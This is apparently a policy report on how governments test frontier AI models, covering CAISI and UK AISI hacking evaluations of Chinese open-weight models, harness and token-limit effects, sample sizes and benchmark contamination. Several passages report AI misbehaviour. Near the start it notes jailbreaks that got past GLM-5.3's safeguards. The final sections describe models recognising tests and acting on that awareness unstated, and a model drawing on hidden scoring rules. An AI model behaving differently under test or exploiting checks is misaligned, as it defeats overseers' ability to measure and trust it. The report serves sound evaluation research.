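Several organizations tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and at first limited it to trusted partners. Z.ai later published the weights. On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that researchers at Anthropic got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Irregular, a private security firm,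 found that it could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) said that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good at writing attack code as the previous model.

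Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an obvious interest in showing that Z.ai's safeguards are weak, but anyone who doubts the result can download the model and try to repeat it.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

CAISI's announcement of its 2025 DeepSeek report carried a political message. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was carrying out the President's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. These reports include American models only for comparison, so CAISI might never publish a report on a serious fault in one of them.

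The choice of benchmarks is also open to dispute. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, while CAISI placed it level with the older GPT-5. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This rules out picking tests afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are a fair sample of what users need. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers cannot train on its questions, but this also means outsiders cannot check it. GLM-5.2 is about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 36 points behind on PortBench. The gap may be wider on PortBench because Z.ai trained its model on material from public tests, or just because PortBench is harder.

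In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, pointed out that the American models in the comparison were unnamed. They averaged 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. The best score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report from the same month was 57.2%, so the unnamed group probably included newer models. Without names, a reader can't tell whether Kimi K3 trailed products on general sale or models that few people could use. The set-up may also have changed between reports, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report and 24% in the Kimi K3 one. Differences of a few points between reports probably mean little.

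For capability tests, it is reasonable to switch off the filters on American models and run Chinese ones unchanged, because downloaded weights come without filters and CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place. The safeguard comparison is less even, because CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public gets and the Chinese ones as bare weights. Z.ai's own online service may have filters too. CAISI's safeguard comparison is the right one for an official worried about hackers who run their own copies, but it could mislead a business choosing between two online services.

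Some of CAISI's choices and findings favour the Chinese companies. It used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests and noted that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. It found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks, which hide malicious instructions in material such as emails, worked on GLM-5.2. It also reported that DeepSeek was more expensive than a comparable American model in 2025 but cheaper on most tests in 2026. These results are hard to explain if CAISI simply wanted to make Chinese models look bad. The better-founded complaints are that it doesn't name the models in the Kimi K3 comparison or publish equally detailed reports on American models.

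### Easy to test, impossible to recall

The main obstacle to testing an open-weight model is hardware. Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi-K3.1-Pro, one of its newest models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, a type CAISI uses.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can download them as soon as government testers can. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came 34 days after that model's announcement. By then, people around the world may have had copies that Z.ai could not withdraw.

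Testers can start earlier if the developer puts a model online before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, so it is less certain than other models' scores.

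Kimi K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of those 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. In one of ten attempts, it completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and was built to be breakable. If the model had proved much more dangerous, neither government would have had an obvious way to stop a Chinese company from releasing its weights.

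Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered online on 24 October with a promise to publish the weights by 4 November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. UK AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on 8 December, about a month after the weights. On three new simulated networks, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, an American model to which Anthropic restricts access.

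The British testers did not have to jailbreak or modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Moonshot may still have described its work accurately, because breaking into a network takes skills besides writing exploits. But an official who relied on the company's account in October would have had a poor idea of what the model could do.

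A foreign model whose developer never publishes the weights is harder to test. American officials have no power to enter a company's offices in Beijing, so if the company won't cooperate, they may have only the public interface. They couldn't switch off the model's filters, and the company could recognize the tester's account and connect it to a different model. The company would also receive every test question, so officials couldn't use the NSA's classified benchmark. Sometimes there is no public interface. In the first days of GLM-5.3, only trusted partners could use it.

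### Protecting the weights and the test questions

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can remove its refusals. Each additional copy gives thieves another target, and a government computer holding every leading company's unreleased models would be an exceptionally valuable one.

The government can do much of the testing without a copy of the model. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud-based APIs, with the companies' filters off for the capability tests. But this method sends the test questions to someone else's computers. If a developer kept the questions and they ended up in its next training run, even by accident, the test would lose its value. Testers can't send classified questions over an ordinary commercial service, so the developer has to bring the model to a secure site for those. This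 may be why CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

Engineers are also working on ways to run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets. The developer and the tester each send encrypted material to a sealed section of a computer chip, which runs the test and releases only the scores. CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for such tests. A sealed test is less flexible than an ordinary one, because if a model does something strange halfway through, the tester may need the developer's permission to run anything new to investigate it.

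Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization, and agencies can withhold confidential business information from public records requests. But punishing an official after a leak would not recover the weights. A mandate would also need a rule on how agencies may use the models, since the NSA has an interest in them. A company that had to submit a model for a month of testing could reasonably ask for proof that the agency had deleted it afterwards.

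These are reasons to match the access to the question being tested. By default, a developer could provide an early interface with the filters off and the full reasoning visible, along with the public version for testing safeguards. Officials could demand the weights when they needed them, such as for a classified test or further training, and training records when they had a specific question about the model's origins. Senator Warner's bill would instead require the weights of every covered model. The NSA could then run more thorough tests, but it would also hold the weights of many models that it could have tested well enough without them.

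### Whether American testers go first

Developers may also have to decide which government gets a new model first. UK AISI has published test results for several American models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked that American agencies test new models before UK AISI does. The report is thinly sourced, but it is consistent with doubts in May about whether companies could still share their models with allied countries. Section 3 of EO 14409 gives officials no power to require that American agencies go first.

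American officials have some reason to want to test American models before foreign governments do. If a model turned out to have a dangerous new ability, they would learn of it first, and fewer people would have access to the model while its developer decided what to do.

Taking turns uses up time, however. If a developer has a model ready for testing 30 days before its launch and American agencies take the first 20, the British have 10, and the developer has to delay the launch if the British need more. The public could also lose information, because UK AISI publishes findings on American models, while CAISI's recent published assessments are all of Chinese ones. CAISI benefits from British work too, since it ran its GLM-5.2 agent tests with Inspect, a program that UK AISI built.

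The two institutes could test together, as they did before the release of an American model in 2024 and again with Kimi K3. They would not have to decide which tests first, and the developer would have to set up access only once.

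## Giving different models the same test

Even after officials have access to several models, giving them all the same test is harder than it looks. "The same test" can mean at least four things, and making a test the same in one sense may make it different in another.

### Four meanings of "the same test"

Testers can give every model the same tasks, such as one set of 100 hacking problems. They can also keep the conditions the same, with one harness, one set of tools and one limit on how much each model may write. They can aim for equal elicitation, so that each score comes equally close to the best the model can do. Or they can hold every model to the same standard of acceptable risk and use whatever tests show whether each model meets it. For example, the standard might be that no product on sale may help a novice break into a hospital's network.

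A test with identical tasks and conditions can still bring out more of one model's ability than another's. In *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI varied the number of tokens that models could use on a set of hacking tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, meaning it had an 80% chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled human 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, its horizon was about four hours. Older models gained less from the extra tokens. A limit of 2.5 million therefore comes fairly close to showing what an older model can do, but shows only about a sixth of the newer model's four-hour horizon. To test both equally well, a tester would have to give the newer model more tokens.

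An equal standard of risk is harder to define. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) propose one for hacking in *CyberDualEval*. They took 430 vulnerable programs and asked models to explain each flaw, demonstrate it, and write a working attack. The demonstrations were difficult to judge because one that merely crashes a program gives an attacker little, while one that runs commands on someone else's server is almost an attack already. Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that needed less work to become an attack, and the researchers treated 3 and 4 as risky.

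In a test of whether the ratings were meaningful, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote working attacks for 15 of 27 flaws without help and for 26 when given a level-4 demonstration to start from. The scale therefore measures something real. But pairs of experts agreed on which side of the line a demonstration fell only 82% of the time, so an official who applied this standard to every developer would still get different rulings from two experts in about 18% of cases.

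### The harness and its tools

A harness (some researchers call it a scaffold) carries messages between a model and its test environment. It also determines how the instructions are worded, what happens after an error and when the run stops. These choices can change the score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

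Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered a controlled comparison of five models in three harnesses. Each model attempted 139 questions for general-purpose assistants three times in each harness. One harness let the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third made the model write a full plan before acting. On the harder questions, the choice of harness moved Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by only 6. Among the Anthropic models, the strongest gained the most from the more structured harnesses, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

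The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools.

The harness matters most for uniform testing when it affects one model much more than another. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks that cross languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex harness. The success rate of the Chinese model GLM-5.1 varied by less than one percentage point across harnesses. If a government ran this benchmark in Codex for every model, Opus 4.8 would score more than 22 points lower than in Claude Code, while GLM-5.1's score would barely change.

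The same harness can even lower one model's score and raise another's. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One harness split each question into parts and gave them to separate copies of the model. Opus 4.6's safety score fell by 16.8 points in this harness, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The harness had dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, so the copies were answering a different kind of question from the benchmark's.

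Other studies found much smaller effects, mostly in coding. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the same model's score differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, although the tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code in Claude Code, in their developers' own harnesses and in an open-source one, and the models ranked in the same order each time. These results are good evidence that a single competent harness can rank models on coding tasks. They give less support to a rule that depends on the score itself, such as a threshold for deciding which models are covered, because an 8-point shift could move a model across the threshold.

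Officials could let each developer supply its own harness, but the risk of doing so depends on what a high score leads to. A company selling a coding assistant would send its best harness, while a company facing restrictions if its model hacks too well would have a reason to send a mediocre one. Testers should therefore also run every model in a common harness and investigate any that scores higher there than in its developer's harness.

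Tools seem to matter less when one can substitute for another. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking test that several governments ran together. Removing either the tool for running Python programs or the tools for system commands had no significant effect on two models' scores. A model that lost one could do much of the same work with the other. The result would probably be different for a tool with no substitute, such as a web browser.

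### Tokens, time and attempts

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of how token limits affect scores. The team, mostly at UK AISI, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them keep submitting new answers. The two right-hand columns show the average gains in points.

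| Benchmark | Subject | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from more tokens | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
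| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

More tokens added little in software repair because the usual limit was already high. UK AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, but it measures that gain from a starting point of 1 million tokens. In medicine, extra tokens made almost no difference even when the starting limit was very low, so no single multiple of the usual limit would suit every subject.

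EO 14409 covers hacking, and all ten models that UK AISI tested on its shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. A government that tested every model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would have concluded that none of them could complete the attack.

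If testers limited hours instead of tokens, the results would also depend on the speed of the computers running the model. Officials would use the developer's computers when testing a closed model through its online service and the government's when running downloaded weights, so the same number of hours might allow very different amounts of work.

Testers who allow several attempts must also choose whether to tell the model when it gets something wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they did not. Which setting is more realistic depends on the danger being tested. A hacker can usually see at once whether a break-in worked, but someone following a model's instructions for making a toxin may not find out until much later, if at all.

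Giving a model several attempts also shows how consistent it is. In the joint hacking test, one model took ten attempts at each of 79 fairly easy tasks and had mixed results on 45 of them.

### Safeguards, kinds of input and scoring

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters either refused questions they flagged as dangerous or passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing firm Vals AI published two scores for Fable 5 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, in second place, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 would not, and 55.56%, in 94th place, when every refusal counted as a failure. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the first includes another model's answers and the second treats a refusal as not knowing the answer.

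Testing with safeguards on can also exaggerate how capable open-weight models are relative to closed ones. Five of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused and had the highest success rates on both risky and safe tasks, completing 59% to 64% of the risky ones. Their lead reflects both skill and willingness to comply, which a test with safeguards on cannot separate.

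Safeguards may also respond differently to different kinds of input. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a study of AI agents doing biological research, found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology involved. An alarming word could trigger a refusal of a harmless task, while a real hazard hidden in a protein-structure file went unnoticed. A tester who only typed requests in plain English would therefore overrate these safeguards.

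The format of a question matters even in a text-only test. Gringras gave models the same items as multiple-choice and open questions, and safety scores differed by roughly 5 to 20 points between the two. The scoring method also changed, because a program could read the multiple-choice answers but another AI model had to judge the open ones. Scoring alone can change conclusions. If Gringras had used a simple keyword search to identify refusals, four of five exploratory findings would have changed, and some would have reversed.

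All of Gringras's questions were text. Testing pictures and speech fairly is harder. A photograph of a typed request also tests whether the model can read the photograph, so a model might pass only because it failed to read the request. A tester would need harmless pictures that are equally hard to read to tell good safeguards from an inability to read the picture. NIST has started on part of this problem with AITE, a program that tests models on data their developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will begin with models that handle both images and text.

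### What happened when governments tested together

Government testing bodies have run three joint exercises to find out how much these choices matter. The bodies belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore.

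In the first exercise, in November 2024, the members tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with two programs, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. They then compared their methods and discussed how the differences had affected the results. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris in February 2025. It examined whether results changed with the language of the test and how automated graders compared with human ones.

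The third exercise moved from conversation to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Participants came from nine of the network's members, not including the United States. In the part Singapore led, two models used simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were innocent but included a file with hidden malicious instructions, or gave the agent a chance to leak private information by mistake. An agent passed by refusing the malicious requests and completing the innocent ones safely.

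A large closed model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. A smaller open-weight model passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. English had a slight overall advantage, which came only from the larger model. Each model attempted each task once, so each language's score has a 95% margin of about 7 or 8 points. The gap between the best and worst languages is well outside that margin, but most of the smaller gaps are probably due to chance.

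The graders and the tools also differed between languages. Each institute labelled the results in its own languages, and Seah and colleagues noticed that some people forced every case into "pass" or "fail" while others were more willing to call a case impossible to judge. Faulty translations broke some of the tools. A low score in one language might therefore reflect a strict grader or a badly translated tool.

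This is also where the institutes most clearly got different results from the same model. Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes mostly labelled the output, so the exercise was not set up to compare the institutes' scores. But people looking at the same record of an agent's actions sometimes disagreed about whether it had done harm. For example, they had to decide whether sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name counts as a leak. A compulsory test would need written answers to such questions beforehand, or a developer could fairly object that its result depended on who did the grading.

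Automated grading did not solve the problem. Two AI models also graded the agents. The larger model's verdicts differed from the human ones in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller model's in 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

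For the hacking part, UK AISI, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia tested two open-source models on two benchmarks. They agreed on a common set-up and then each changed different settings. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting, and most setting changes had little effect. One exception was temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. One model did worse at high temperatures while the other barely changed, so giving both the same temperature did not treat them equally. The second model may have barely changed because it had additional settings that ruled out unlikely words.

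The same part of the exercise produced evidence against always raising the token limit. One model ran out of tokens in 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark, but doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million hardly improved its score. It had been spending its tokens on unproductive approaches. UK AISI's later results for newer models look very different, so a tester can't tell whether more tokens would help just because a model runs out, and has to raise the limit to find out.

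### What NIST and ISO/IEC standards settle

NIST has drafted voluntary guidance on running this kind of test. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft, numbered NIST AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmarks of language models. The public could comment on it until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed CAISI to research on how reliable AI agents are, which an average score can conceal.

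*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on this draft and partly answers how uniform a test should be. It recommends that testers always score different models' output by the same criteria, with the same graders. How far they should standardize the prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Testers comparing how models respond to a particular prompt should keep it fixed, but those measuring the most a model can do should adapt the prompt to the model, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its ability.

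The guide also warns against repeatedly adjusting prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, a common mistake that results in prompts suited unusually well to those questions. It recommends adjusting prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final score, though it calls this split a rule of thumb. It also tells testers to record every setting they tried and discarded.

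But it leaves out much of what a mandate would need, including tests of safeguards, studies of human uplift, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft. It also treats as an open question whether a version of a test that uses less computing still counts as good practice, which would matter a good deal to a government testing dozens of models.

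NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark results, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of questions that the test represents. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST warns that the two may differ and need to be calculated separately.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model solves the same 60 of 100 tasks every time a tester runs them. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, with no uncertainty. But the 100 tasks are only a sample of the hacking problems that exist, and another 100 might have been easier or harder for this model. Its generalized accuracy is therefore estimated at 60%, with a 95% margin of error of almost 10 points. An official who wants to know how dangerous the model is outside the test needs the generalized accuracy, but developers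 and testers often report only the benchmark accuracy.

To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST fits a statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty, much as CAISI did in scoring DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST tested the method on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks and found that it measured uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods. NIST presents the method as an addition to existing practice. The report does not specify a harness, a token limit or a passing score, and a precise margin of error would still be misleading if the test did a poor job of eliciting what the model can do.

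International standards leave these choices open too. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish technical standards that companies and governments can adopt. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets out how an organization should manage its AI work, and a company can meet it whatever its models score. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of programs that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. Measuring these is much simpler than testing an agent. ISO/IEC 17025 sets general competence requirements for testing laboratories. A government could use it to accredit AI testers, who would then have to document their methods and check their equipment. But a laboratory could meet the standard while giving every model far too few tokens.

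### How many tasks a comparison needs

Even a well-designed test can be too small to tell two models apart. Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 hacking tasks, and the tester draws a separate random set for each from a large collection. A solves 60% and B solves 52%. The standard error of the 8-point gap is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.070

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 14 points. The true gap could be anything from 22 points in A's favour to 6 points in B's, so the test cannot rank them.

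A larger test could. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The number of tasks each model must attempt is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.48) / 0.08² ≈ 600

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Because the gap appears squared in the formula, halving it to 4 points would raise the number to about 2,400. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances.

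The tester can do better by giving both models the same tasks. Suppose that on 100 shared tasks both models solve 46, neither solves 34, only A solves 14 and only B solves 6. The scores are still 60% and 52%. But on 80 of the tasks the two models did equally well, so the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks largely cancels out. The comparison depends on the other 20, and the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 + 0.06 − 0.08²) / 0.08² ≈ 240

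This is well under half the original number. But with only 100 shared tasks, the margin is still nearly 9 points, which is slightly too wide to rank A above B.

The saving depends on how often the two models succeed and fail on the same tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives a rough idea of its size. Across 642 coding tasks, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%. Giving both models the same tasks removes roughly that 32%, so it would cut the 600 by about a third, to around 400.

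Averaging several runs of the same tasks also helps by reducing random variation in scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 of the same 15 when the researchers repeated the run with identical settings. In the joint hacking test, most of the benefit of repetition came from the first five attempts. But 100 tasks run six times are less informative than 600 different tasks, because repetition can't correct for an unrepresentative selection.

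Many official tests are much smaller than these numbers. UK AISI's set of short hacking tasks has 71, and ExploitBench, which CAISI and UK AISI used for Kimi K3, has 41. Small tests can still show large gaps between models, since scores of 70% and 30% on 41 tasks differ by about twice the margin of error, but they cannot rank models whose scores are close. The recommended split makes the shortage of tasks worse, because a tester who followed it would need 800 to 1,200 tasks in all to keep 240 for the final score.

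Giving models the same tasks helps only when the aim is to compare them. If the law sets a fixed threshold, each model's score has to be judged on its own. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a model solves 55 of 100 tasks. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model's true ability could be on either side of the threshold. About 380 tasks would reduce the margin to 5 points. Any mandate with a threshold should therefore specify whether officials treat a borderline model as covered. They probably should, since the full evaluation that follows can correct a mistake.

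### One fixed test or a common core

A government could give every model one fixed test, or it could combine a common core with further tests suited to each model.

The best argument for a single fixed test is that it leaves officials little room for favouritism, because every developer gets the same tasks, harness and limits. A fixed test is also cheaper and lets officials compare this year's models with last year's. This is why UK AISI has kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress in hacking, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains. If the aim is only to rank models, the evidence is fairly encouraging. Starace cites Ndzomga (2026), who compared 33 harnesses on eight benchmarks and found that the ranking of models stayed stable while their scores did not.

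Fixed tests become too easy as models improve, however. UK AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. The longest task would take a human 12 hours, so the test could no longer show where the two models' abilities ended. The limit makes newer models look weaker than they are, but without it, success rates are so high that UK AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

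The argument for adding tests suited to each model is that officials need to know what a determined attacker could do with it, for example to a power station. Attackers can choose a better harness, buy more tokens and send a photograph instead of a typed request. The tests would differ depending on whether a model's weights are public and which tools and kinds of input it uses, but officials can apply the same standard of risk to every model.

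The added tests bring back the discretion that a fixed test removes. An agency that disliked a company could spend three months drawing out what that company's model can do and only three days on its rival's. The law could limit this by fixing the rules on effort before anyone sees a score. Each model might get the same number of staff days for adapting the prompts and harness, and testers would then keep raising the token limit until the score stopped improving or the limit reached a published maximum. UK AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which would help set that maximum. Testers would also have to give the developer a record of the settings they tried and discarded, so the developer could check whether they had followed the rules.

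The combined approach is better for a mandate if officials keep the two kinds of result separate. They should use the common core to compare developers and track progress over time, and should repeat part of it on older models whenever they replace tasks that are no longer useful. They should base decisions about danger on the highest score from any fair set-up, because an attacker needs only one set-up that works. If a model scored 30% on the core and 65% with a better harness and more tokens, officials should publish the 30% beside other models' core scores and base their safety decision on the 65%.

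## How a model's behaviour under test can mislead the tester

A tester can choose good tasks, a suitable harness and a generous token limit and still get a wrong answer. The model may have seen the tasks in training, or it may recognize the test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. It may also perform below its ability, or cheat to score points. Some of these problems raise a score and others lower it, so a tester has to check for each one separately.

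### Tasks the model saw in training

When test questions get into a model's training data, its score partly measures memory. Testers call this contamination. The clearest sign is a model that writes out test questions the tester hasn't shown it.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this sign in four Chinese base models, which have had general training on text but have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a question from one of 20 public benchmarks, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full with the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, one of them with a typing error ("examble") intact, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%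 of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | Developer | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 |

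ERNIE drops from first place to last. Its true ability is probably between the two figures, since it might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them.

A complete match is very strong evidence of contamination, except where a benchmark's questions closely resemble one another. The absence of a match proves much less, because a model can benefit from a question it saw in training without being able to recite it, and because developers of closed models rarely let outsiders use the base version.

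With a finished model, a tester can change the tasks slightly and see whether the score falls. On 89 software tasks with altered requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. This check is less certain because the altered tasks may be harder. A task to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach gave more specific evidence. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included exact vocal ranges, which the task did not mention but a hidden scoring program checks. An automated judge found hidden rules of this kind in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, and on 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

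### Recognizing the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 records of test sessions and 333 of real use. The researchers asked each model questions such as whether a session served a practical purpose or was an assessment. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test session as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

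The scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87, GPT-5.4 scored 0.83, and four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Among the models tested from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which probably recognize tests more often.

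The ranking is less certain than the general level. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in ratings of real sessions depended on which model had produced the session, enough to reorder the ranking. The scores above do not correct for this. Their method also assumes that models answer honestly, and it measures whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it considers this unprompted.

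Testers sometimes find signs in a model's written reasoning that it is aware of being tested, but *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online overview, describes a case in which Mythos acted on this awareness without mentioning it in its reasoning. A tester who has the model's weights can examine its internal activity instead. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took this approach with six open-weight models from four families. For all six, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the models' internal activity differs between test and real prompts, but not that the difference affects their behaviour.

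Evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the rate in opposite directions.

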